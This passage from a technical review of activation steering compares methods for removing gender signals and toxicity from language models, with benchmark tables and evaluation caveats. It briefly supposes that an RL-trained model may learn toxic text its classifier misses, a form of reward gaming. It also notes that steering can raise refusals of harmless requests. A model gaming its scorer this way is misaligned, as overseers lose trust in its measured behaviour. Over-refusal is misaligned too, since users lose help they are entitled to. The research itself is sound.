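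De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the measure because they worry that classifiers may make existing imbalances worse. They relate it to equality of opportunity, a standard fairness criterion, and to a principle from political philosophy that people should avoid harming others in ways that compound earlier injustices. If recognition rates are equal, the classifier doesn't shrink the underrepresented group's share any further. Correcting the existing imbalance requires a different target, which moving men's activations to the women's average doesn't provide.

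## Toxic to non-toxic: steering generated text

A researcher can check a profession classifier's answer for each biography against the person's real job, but a language model can continue a sentence in many acceptable ways. The same opening can also lead to a harmless remark on one run and an insult on the next. Tests of toxicity therefore collect many continuations and use another model to score them.

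### The RealToxicityPrompts test

RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) is a collection of sentence openings, each with a toxicity score, so researchers can choose harmless or provocative ones. Singh and colleagues use 10,000 harmless openings, so any toxicity comes from the model and not from the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each for every opening. Perspective API then scores each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

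The test has four measures.

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.
- Perplexity is that of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on the continuations.
- Diversity is the number of different words, word pairs or word triples divided by the number of tokens. Repetitive text scores low.

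Suppose there are only two prompts, each with 25 continuations. For the first prompt, 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.9. The highest score for the second is 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 0.5, although only one of the 50 continuations is toxic. Both measures are highly sensitive to rare toxic continuations, which suits an operator who worries about the worst thing a model might write.

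Singh and colleagues describe toxicity probability as the share of continuations that are toxic, but their figures fit the standard definition above much better. Unsteered GPT-2 large has a toxicity probability of 0.25 and an expected maximum of 0.39. If a quarter of all continuations scored above 0.5, nearly every prompt would have at least one among its 25, unless the toxic ones were heavily concentrated in a few prompts, and the expected maximum would be above 0.5. Under the standard definition, a toxicity probability of 0.25 is possible with only 1.1% of continuations being toxic, because

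1 − (1 − 0.0114)²⁵ ≈ 0.25

This assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If some prompts are riskier than others, the share has to be higher.

### Results on GPT-2

Singh and colleagues fitted both their maps on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw data. The table compares the maps with earlier methods. Its diversity scores are for single words.

| Method | How it works | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
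|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | No steering | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 0.58 |
| PPLM | Gradient steps during generation | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.6 | 0.58 |
| Mean matching | Shift | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 0.58 |
| Mean and covariance matching | Affine map | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 0.54 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 | 0.57 |
| GeDi | A second model guides the choice of words | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.1 | 0.62 |
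| UDDIA | Optimisation during generation | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.8 | 0.51 |
| Goodtriever | Retrieval of stored examples | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 | 0.58 |
| DExperts | Extra models trained on toxic and non-toxic text | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 | 0.56 |

Mean and covariance matching cut the expected maximum toxicity by about a quarter and the toxicity probability by nearly two thirds. It did about as well as DAPT, which requires further training of the model. But DExperts, Goodtriever and UDDIA reduced toxicity more and kept perplexity lower, so on GPT-2 the argument for steering is that it takes little compute, since the maps need neither extra training nor gradients during generation.

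Matching the covariance helped here, as it did with the biographies, but it made the text slightly less natural and more repetitive. In one published sample, the steered continuation ends by repeating the word "science".

### Why the fitted map may not suit unfinished text

Singh and colleagues suggest that the linearity of their maps is another possible reason they fall short of the best methods, besides the mismatch mentioned earlier between the last token of a finished comment and the text a model is still generating.

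The mismatch is easier to understand by following what a shift does at the last layer. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final activation h by an output vector u_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The product u_wᵀh is the token's score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Adding the steering vector v = μ_t − μ_s changes the score by u_wᵀv, so

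P_new(w) ∝ P(w) exp(u_wᵀv)

The change in score doesn't depend on h. If the edit comes after the model's final normalisation step, mean matching therefore adds a fixed bonus or penalty to the score of each token in the vocabulary, and the gate only determines when to apply it. For example, if a swear word has a probability of 4% and a penalty of 2, and the other tokens have no bonus or penalty, its probability falls to about 0.6%.

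The list comes from finished comments. The last token of a comment is often a full stop, and the activation there encodes the model's predictions about what follows the comment. The difference in means therefore reflects how the model's predictions after toxic comments differ from those after non-toxic ones. The model probably predicts more swearing after a comment full of it, so the penalties should fall on roughly the right words. But they may not suit predictions in the middle of a sentence, where the next word could lead to, say, a compliment or an insult.

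Covariance matching changes a token's score by u_wᵀ((W − I)h + b), which depends on the activation h, so unlike mean matching, it can penalise a word in one context and not in another. This may partly explain its advantage, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other explanations.

The gate has the same mismatch. Its two means were computed from finished comments, and an activation from the middle of a sentence could be far from both. Which mean is nearer would then be a poor guide to whether the text is becoming toxic. Singh and colleagues didn't try the obvious remedy, which is to cut the training comments off at random points, record the activation at each cut, and label it by whether the next few words are toxic.

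### Steering every activation

Singh and colleagues also applied their maps to every activation, without the gate. To measure how much this hurt the model's ability to predict ordinary text, they computed the steered model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity in the previous table, by contrast, came from GPT-2 XL scoring the steered model's continuations. A steered model could write natural sentences and still have become worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

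| Map | Activations edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean | Source only | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance | Source only | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean | All | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | All | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

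Without the gate, covariance matching lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.17, below every method in the previous table, though DExperts still had a slightly lower toxicity probability. Perplexity on WikiText-2 more than doubled, to 54.0, compared with a 7% rise with the gate. Singh and colleagues left the ungated version out of their main comparison because of this increase in perplexity.

The toy example suggests why covariance matching does so much harm to non-toxic text. The map in that example, with W = diag(1/2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), halves the spread of the first coordinate because the source cloud is twice as wide as the target cloud. Applied to the target cloud, it moves the mean from (0, 1) to (−1, 2) and halves the first coordinate's spread, which was already correct. In a real model, differences between activations carry information about which word should come next, and shrinking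 them removes some of that information.

Mean matching shifts every activation by the same amount, so it keeps those differences. Without the gate, it reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.28 and a WikiText-2 perplexity of 23.7, both slightly better than covariance matching with the gate. It did slightly worse on toxicity probability and on the perplexity of the continuations. The gate is therefore essential for covariance matching, but with mean matching it mostly lessens both the damage and the toxicity reduction, which an operator can also do by lowering the steering strength.

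### Activation Transport on Gemma 2 and Llama 3

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Activation Transport on two newer models from 2024. They took 1,000 random openings from RealToxicityPrompts and generated a continuation of each. A RoBERTa classifier, which is a small model trained to detect toxicity, and Llama 3 8B Instruct separately labelled each continuation as toxic or not. The table gives the percentage each labelled toxic, averaged over five runs for the steered models.

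| Method | Gemma 2 2B: classifier | Gemma 2 2B: judge | Llama 3 8B: classifier | Llama 3 8B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Activation Addition | 3.96 | 13.43 | 5.57 | 15.73 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 9.04 | 1.90 | 8.12 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 0.74 | 5.36 | 1.60 | 6.53 |
| Mean matching | 0.54 | 4.10 | 1.38 | 5.60 |
| Activation Transport | 0.56 | 4.14 | 1.35 | 6.68 |

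AURA weakens individual neurons according to how well they separate toxic from non-toxic text, and the other methods are familiar from earlier sections.

Activation Transport reduced toxic continuations by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama, as measured by the classifier. The reductions were only 3.2 and 2.2 when the judge rated the same continuations. The researchers chose each method's strength and type of layer by its classifier score on this test, considering only settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1 point. That choice favours low classifier scores and could explain part of the difference.

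Mean matching did about as well as Activation Transport on three of the four counts and somewhat better on the fourth. A rate of 0.56% on 1,000 prompts is only five or six toxic continuations per run, too few to distinguish the best methods on Gemma. Both methods worked best at a strength of 1, as the theory predicts. Activation Transport lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

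### LinEAS and a harder set of prompts

The LinEAS experiments used much less data, only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw dataset. Rodríguez and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and on the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), which provoke toxic answers far more often. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of outputs that a RoBERTa classifier labeled toxic, first on RealToxicityPrompts and then on TET.

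| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.0 / 23.1 | 4.0 / 13.4 | 4.3 / 18.6 | 3.9 / 25.2 |
| Prompting | 4.1 / 21.0 | 4.6 / 12.3 | 4.2 / 15.7 | 6.8 / 21.2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 1.9 / 18.2 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 2.8 / 15.2 | 3.0 / 20.7 |
| Activation Transport | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 16.0 |
| LinEAS | 1.1 / 12.7 | 0.7 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 12.1 | 1.9 / 15.4 |
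| Reinforcement learning | 1.1 / 7.9 | 0.8 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 5.1 | 1.3 / 6.6 |

LinEAS beat the other steering methods on every model except DeepSeek, where Activation Transport did slightly better. LinEAS lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1 point. Its clearest success was on Gemma, where it cut the rate of toxic outputs by a factor of about 5.5 on RealToxicityPrompts and 3.3 on TET.

In the prompting condition, each model received the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt. This lowered toxicity slightly on TET, but on RealToxicityPrompts it raised toxicity in three of the four models. The models may have treated the instruction as more text to continue.

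The reinforcement learning baseline had an advantage because its training rewarded outputs that the test's own classifier rated as non-toxic. The paper describes LinEAS as often on par with this baseline. On RealToxicityPrompts, that is true for the two smaller models. On TET, reinforcement learning did better on all four models, and on the two 7-billion-parameter models it produced less than half as many toxic outputs as LinEAS. Part of that lead could come from learning to produce toxic text that the classifier misses. LinEAS was about ten times faster to train.

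Contrastive Activation Addition is missing from the table because it broke some of the models when applied at every layer. On DeepSeek, it reduced toxicity to 0.07% on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.33% on TET, far below every other method. But perplexity on Wikipedia rose above 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48% to 23%, about the same as guessing among four answers. A low toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of whether the model still works, since gibberish is rarely toxic.

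### Helpful as a target

The label "non-toxic" excludes toxic text but doesn't specify what should replace it. A refusal, a change of subject and a row of full stops are all non-toxic. Avoiding toxicity may be enough for a model that continues a news story, because the rest of the story determines what a good continuation looks like. But a chat assistant that answered every rude question with a refusal would get a perfect score for avoiding toxicity and be of little use.

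A narrower target such as "helpful" specifies what should replace the toxicity, but it introduces confounds. Helpful answers are probably longer and more formal than toxic comments, and a steering vector from toxic to helpful would include these differences. Helpful text may also be the wrong continuation. For example, if a character in a story is about to shout an insult, advice would not fit the scene.

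Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to steer Llama 2 7B Chat from toxicity to helpfulness. Because chat models often refuse simple requests for toxic text, they prompted the model with provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts that had toxicity scores of at least 0.5. They scored the outputs with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on BERT. The unsteered model scored 0.371.

| Strength | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
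|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

MidSteer lowered toxicity by about a quarter at a strength of 5. Reflection, the plain steering method in this comparison, had almost no effect on toxicity at any strength. At a strength of 5, it also reduced the helpfulness score given by a reward model from 0.117 to 0.029, and the average score for writing about four unrelated concepts, such as creativity and mathematics, from 8.5 to 3.1 out of 10. With MidSteer, neither score changed much.

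MidSteer's scores rise and fall from one strength to the next, so differences of 0.02 are probably noise. The drop to 0.281 is large enough to look real, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. This suggests that MidSteer removed some of the source concept, toxicity, as intended, but there is no sign that it added the target concept, helpfulness.

The results on Qwen 2.5 14B were weaker. The unsteered model had a toxicity score of 0.265. MidSteer raised it slightly at strengths of 1 to 3, and its best score was 0.245, at a strength of 4. Reflection got as low as 0.239, but its helpfulness score fell by more than half.

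Even these experiments, published in 2026, use models from 2023 and 2024, as do the other 2026 toxicity results in earlier sections, which come from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Newer chat models may behave differently. If their training has already made toxic text rare, steering has less to correct, and the remaining toxicity may be subtler and harder to capture with a single direction.

### Why the scores can't be ranked together

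The results for unsteered GPT-2 (0.39) and unsteered Llama 2 (0.371) measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two models are about equally toxic.

| Experiment | Prompts | Scorer | What the number means | Without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-2 large | Harmless | Perspective API | Average of the worst score in 25 continuations | 0.39 |
| Activation Transport, Gemma 2 2B | Random | RoBERTa classifier | Share of toxic continuations | 4.2% |
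| Activation Transport, Gemma 2 2B | Random | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Share of toxic continuations | 13.4% |
| LinEAS, Gemma 2 2B | TET | RoBERTa classifier | Share of toxic continuations | 13.4% |
| MidSteer, Llama 2 7B Chat | Provocative | Detoxify | Toxicity score of the outputs | 0.371 |

Three of the rows describe the same unsteered model, and its measured toxicity more than triples when the scorer or the prompts change. The number of continuations per prompt matters just as much. If 1.1% of continuations are toxic, a test with one continuation per prompt gives a rate of about 1%, while a test that counts a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic can give a rate of up to 25%.

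A judge's errors can distort the measured reduction in toxicity as well as the raw scores. Suppose steering cuts the true share of toxic text from 10% to 1%, a tenfold reduction. If a judge flags all the toxic text but also 3% of the harmless text, the measured share falls from 12.7% to 4.0%, a reduction of about 3.2 times. Such false alarms could explain why the Llama judge found smaller reductions than the classifier did in the Activation Transport experiments, although the classifier may also have missed some of the remaining toxic text.

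The choice of scorer can even determine whether toxicity appears to rise or fall. In the same experiments on Llama 3 8B, Activation Addition slightly lowered toxicity according to the classifier and slightly raised it according to the judge. Both differences are small, but they could easily reverse a ranking of two similar methods.

The same method can also score differently in two papers that use the same model, prompts and type of classifier. On Gemma 2 2B, Activation Transport left 0.56% of continuations toxic in its original paper and 1.60% in the LinEAS paper. The LinEAS paper applied the maps to the attention outputs instead of after the normalisation steps, and fitted them on only 32 sentences per side. These differences could explain the gap.

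Scores from Perspective API can also become impossible to reproduce, because it is an online service whose operator can update the model or withdraw it. Singh and colleagues took their baseline figures from a 2023 paper, so any change to the service in between would affect the comparison. The newer experiments here use classifiers that anyone can download, such as the RoBERTa model and Detoxify. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so a researcher can use it to score old and new outputs by the same standard, even if that standard is flawed.

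Methods can be safely compared only when one team ran them on the same model and prompts, with the same scorer. So the evidence that LinEAS beats Activation Transport is reasonably good, but the published numbers don't establish whether MidSteer beats either of them.

### What counts as toxic

All these results depend on someone's judgment of which texts are toxic, and people disagree about this. A Perspective score of 0.5 means a reader is as likely as not to find the text toxic. That score could come from a mildly rude remark or from a joke that half of readers find vicious and half find funny. Under the test's threshold, either text counts as toxic at 0.51 and non-toxic at 0.49.

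Yes-or-no training labels hide the same disagreement. A comment that three of five annotators call toxic counts as much towards μ_s as one that all five do. If the individual votes are available, an operator can keep this information by weighting each comment by the share rᵢ of annotators who called it toxic:

μ_s = Σ rᵢhᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Random labelling errors would only shorten the steering vector, as the earlier toy example showed. But disagreement about labels tends to be systematic. It is probably most common for sarcasm, swearing between friends and slurs that a group uses about itself, so how these cases are labelled can change the vector's direction as well as its length.

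Profanity is the most common of these problems. Singh and colleagues print six continuations before and after steering. All six unsteered versions contain a swear word, but only about half insult anyone. In one, the writer is complaining about the cold. The steered versions contain no swear words, but sometimes the subject changes too. For example, a report about Canadian broadcasters and an insult to Donald Trump becomes one about misconduct in an Australian political party. Six chosen examples can't establish how often these changes occur, but they illustrate how avoiding profanity can lower the toxicity score.

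Mean matching at the last layer is especially likely to reduce profanity more than hostility, because it works as a fixed list of word penalties. It can easily penalise swear words, but a hostile sentence like "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" contains no word that a general penalty could sensibly target. Edits at earlier layers could in principle do better, since later layers can combine the edit with the context. Testing this would require rating profanity and hostility separately, which a single toxicity score doesn't do.

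An operator who wants to reduce hostility but not swearing can include politely worded hostility in the source set and friendly swearing in the target set. Both sets would then contain some profanity, and much of its effect would cancel when one set's mean activation is subtracted from the other's.

Dialect is harder to deal with because the bias can enter both the training labels and the test. Toxicity classifiers have a well-known tendency to rate African-American English (AAE) as more toxic than similar text in Standard American English (SAE). Suppose that, because of biased labels, 20% of the toxic comments but only 10% of the non-toxic ones are in AAE, and that writing in AAE instead of SAE shifts an activation by d on average. The steering vector then contains the term

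(0.10 − 0.20)d = −0.1d

so steering also pushes the text a tenth of the way from AAE to SAE. At a strength of 5, it pushes it half of the way. The gate would also be more likely to edit harmless AAE text, because that text lies slightly closer to the toxic mean.

If the scorer has the same bias, it will count the change of dialect as a reduction in toxicity, so the error would improve the result on the usual test. Singh and colleagues study dialect in their sentiment experiment but don't break down their toxicity results by dialect. An operator could check for the problem by running harmless text in both dialects through the gate and comparing how often it triggers. Balancing the dialects within the toxic and non-toxic sets would remove the dialect term from the vector, but only if the remaining comments are labeled fairly.

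## Checking how reliable the steering is and what else it changes

A toxicity scorer can rate text as less toxic when only its dialect has changed, and it can also give gibberish a good score. An operator therefore needs several measurements to find out whether an edit worked and what else it changed. Each check below compares the steered model with the unsteered one on the same inputs.

| Check | What to measure | What a failure looks like |
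|---|---|---|
| Source concept | How often the source appears on inputs where the unsteered model shows it | Provocative prompts still get toxic replies |
| Target concept | How often the target appears on those same inputs | The insults disappear, but refusals or gibberish replace them |
| Unrelated concepts | Replies to inputs that involve neither concept, including close neighbours of the source | Polite criticism turns into praise |
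| General ability | Accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions | The model fails problems it used to solve |
| Fluency | A judge's rating or another model's perplexity | Repeated words and broken grammar |
| Variation across inputs | The change on each input as well as the average | The average improves while a third of the inputs get worse |

These checks differ for the biographies because the model writes no text, so fluency doesn't apply. To check the source concept, the operator trains a new classifier on the edited activations and tests whether it can still recover gender. To check the target, the operator compares the men's edited activations with the women's. The operator uses the profession classifier's accuracy to check both unrelated information and general ability, and the gap in each profession to check variation.

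Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used eleven measures of side effects, including general knowledge, easy mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Their knowledge test only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so a steered model could rank the right answer first and still write nonsense. It helps to include a test that requires a written solution, as their mathematics problems do. Methods that did well on most of the measures did not reliably avoid refusing harmless requests, which is a side effect to watch for when steering away from toxicity.

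A good control is to steer with a vector unrelated to the concept. Yang and colleagues made one by splitting the training examples at random, ignoring the labels, and taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. If such a vector changes the output as much as a real one of the same length, the effect has little to do with the concept. They also tried reversing the real vectors. Weak steering with some methods raised the MMLU accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the opposite direction produced either no gain or a loss. This suggests that the gain came from those particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

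### Why a lower source score isn't enough

Suppose the source is "toxic", the target is "helpful", and an operator tests 100 provocative prompts.

| Reply | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 5 |
| Helpful | 60 | 25 |
| Refusal or change of subject | 0 | 40 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 30 |

Toxic replies fell by almost 90%, but helpful replies fell by more than half. A toxicity classifier wouldn't detect the loss of helpful replies, because refusals and gibberish also get low toxicity scores. The totals also don't show which replies changed. All 25 helpful replies could come from prompts that already got helpful replies before the edit, in which case the edit turned no toxic replies into helpful ones. The operator has to compare the replies prompt by prompt to find out.

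Scoring only the target has a similar weakness. The judge that Yang and colleagues use for the target concept has instructions to ignore grammar and coherence, so "cat cat cat cat" could get full marks for cats. They took these instructions from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that scores each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: the presence of the target concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

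3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply that just repeats the target word might score 2, 1 and 0, and a fluent refusal might score 0, 1 and 2. Both have an ordinary average of 1 but an overall score of 0.

AxBench tests adding a concept rather than replacing one, so this score doesn't measure whether the source concept is gone. Evaluating a replacement requires a fourth score for that.

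### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how much a contrastive vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a chat model's personality and attitudes. They used 40% of the questions in each set to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test the result.

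For each question, they measured

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(unwanted answer)

where a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. For example, if m is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the unwanted answer.

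Every behaviour tested had some questions with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half of the questions did. A negative slope doesn't necessarily change the answer. If m falls from 3 to 2.5, the probability that the model picks the wanted answer over the other one falls only from 95% to 92%. But a random vector should move about half of the questions the wrong way, so in the worst sets the vector's direction is little help in predicting what will happen to a particular question, even if the average improves.

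Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the answer letters in the examples, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter differed between sets, so a single adjustment can't correct for this bias.

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors with an ordinary prompt and applied them when the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Sets that were easy to steer in one setting tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show. A vector fitted on ordinary conversations might work less well when a user demands insults.

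Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the behaviour or the questions about it, so switching to another model may not help.

### Predicting an unreliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the training activations that steering would be unreliable. They used the same method on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 sets of questions and seven ways of writing the training prompts. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others.

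All seven prompt types moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly best. But about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. Vectors computed from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so quite different directions can steer about equally well.

One useful predictor was directional agreement. For n pairs with source activations sᵢ, target activations tᵢ and steering vector v, it is the average cosine similarity

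(1/n) Σ cos(tᵢ − sᵢ, v)

Two small sets of invented pairs illustrate why it matters.

| Differences between the pairs | Steering vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1), (−3, 0), (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | 0.90 |
| (−6, 1), (2, 3), (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | 0.48 |

The two sets give the same vector, but in the second set the difference (2, 3) points slightly away from that vector. Adding the vector to that pair's source text would not bring it closer to expressing the target the way its partner does.

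The other predictor was how well the two groups separate along the line through their means. The usual measure is the distance between the means divided by the typical standard deviation along that line:

d′ = ‖μ_t − μ_s‖ / √((σ_s² + σ_t²)/2)

In the toy example from earlier sections, the distance is √5 and the variances along the line are 3.4 and 1, so d′ is about 1.5 and the groups overlap considerably. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way when either predictor was higher. Braun also reports statistically significant relationships for both predictors in the later thesis.

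An operator can calculate both numbers before steering. Directional agreement needs matched pairs, while separation works with any labelled set. They are probably more useful for comparing candidate vectors than as a threshold for accepting one, since the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues also doubt whether the results extend to maps that use a matrix, such as mean and covariance matching.

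Collecting more examples makes steering vectors more reproducible. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those computed from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. The vectors in the main experiment were therefore almost perfectly reproducible, but they still moved a third of the questions the wrong way.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

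An operator could also ask the model for the target concept or fine-tune it. AxBench compares these options with steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include it. The Gemma model wrote another 72 without special instructions, to serve as the contrast.

The steered model then answered ten general instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to test it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put this before the user's request. They also used the AUC described earlier to measure how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table shows the results averaged over models and layers.

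| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to activations | | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | | 0.676 |
| LoRA, small trained additions to the weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
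| Linear classifier's normal vector | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means had the highest average detection score, though its lead over ReFT-r1 and the linear classifier was not statistically significant. For steering, it scored more than twice as high as the classifier's normal vector, which supports the earlier evidence for preferring the difference in means. It beat the sparse autoencoder features in 58.7% of comparisons, and it did better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. But its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's, and even its best score, 0.322 on the 9B model, was far below prompting's 1.075 there.

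Detecting a concept is easier than steering, because a direction only has to rank texts with the concept above texts without it. Steering also requires that adding the direction changes the next words without making the rest of the reply worse. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still steer poorly, as with the linear classifier, which was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer.

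The training data may also have made the difference in means less effective. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vector probably includes the difference between their writing styles. The method also averaged activations over all the tokens of finished texts, which worked less well in Ye and colleagues' tests than using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

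AxBench doesn't name a source concept, so its scores mainly measure how well a method adds a target concept, not how well it replaces one concept with another. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes AxBench for using concepts that are often too fine-grained and test prompts that weren't designed for them. The judge is also imperfect, as its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings in a small test, although the human raters agreed with each other no better, at 0.57.

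### Later results on the same benchmark

Several studies from 2026 report better steering scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose sparse autoencoder features by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, and set the strength separately for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with the features for several subject areas scored close to AxBench's LoRA result, but prompting still scored higher. Prompting also scored better with simple tags such as "baseball", so part of the gain may come from easier concepts.

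A trained shift can do much better than the difference in means. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.867 for a "shift adapter" on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. LoRA scored only about 0.64 on that model in the original benchmark, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. The small gap within the newer study suggests that steering is limited more by the choice of shift than by the method of shifting activations.

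A-PSR is the strongest competitor to prompting. It learns steering directions at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), it beat prompting on both AxBench subsets tested, one for each model size. Its replies contained more of the target concept than prompting's did, but on the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Yang and colleagues then compared 23 methods, including A-PSR, on the same two models and measured a wider set of side effects. They used cleaner training data than AxBench, with one model writing both answers to each instruction. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, as changes on the 0 to 2 scale. The first number is for English instructions, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

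| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

In English, steering with the difference in means reduced relevance and fluency almost as much as it strengthened the target concept. In the other languages, both losses more than doubled while the gain stayed the same. A test that measured only the target concept would have missed these losses. The poor English result makes it unlikely that the mixture of writing styles in AxBench's training data was the main problem. Even so, of the eight methods without gradient training, only the difference in means raised the overall score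 by at least 0.1.

Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by expressing each loss as a share of that measure's range and averaging the eleven shares. No activation steering method both produced more of the target than prompting and had a smaller average loss. A-PSR produced more of the target than prompting, but its average loss was 11% of the range on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model.

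This result could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so they tried a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten on both counts in over 99.8% of them. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

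### Where the side effects come from

One explanation is that a steering vector moves useful and harmful coordinates together. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* tests this on Llama 2 7B Chat with yes-or-no reading questions. The model answered 70.5% of them correctly without steering and 71.6% when Inference-Time Intervention, a contrastive method, steered one whole attention head. Steering just one of the head's 128 coordinates raised accuracy to 74.5%. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised it further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it.

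The researchers tried 32 single coordinates, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. Their full method, which selects coordinates automatically, failed to reach the 0.1 gain in Yang and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 2B. The experiment provides more convincing evidence of how a contrastive vector can do harm than of how to avoid that harm.

Side effects can also arise because the model doesn't represent concepts independently, so steering one changes another. Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 case study on reducing social bias as evidence of this. That study steered individual features from a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't directly measure the side effects of a contrastive vector. Gaintseva and colleagues cite the Anthropic study and a 2025 study by Raedler and colleagues when warning that heuristic vector edits can have unintended effects.

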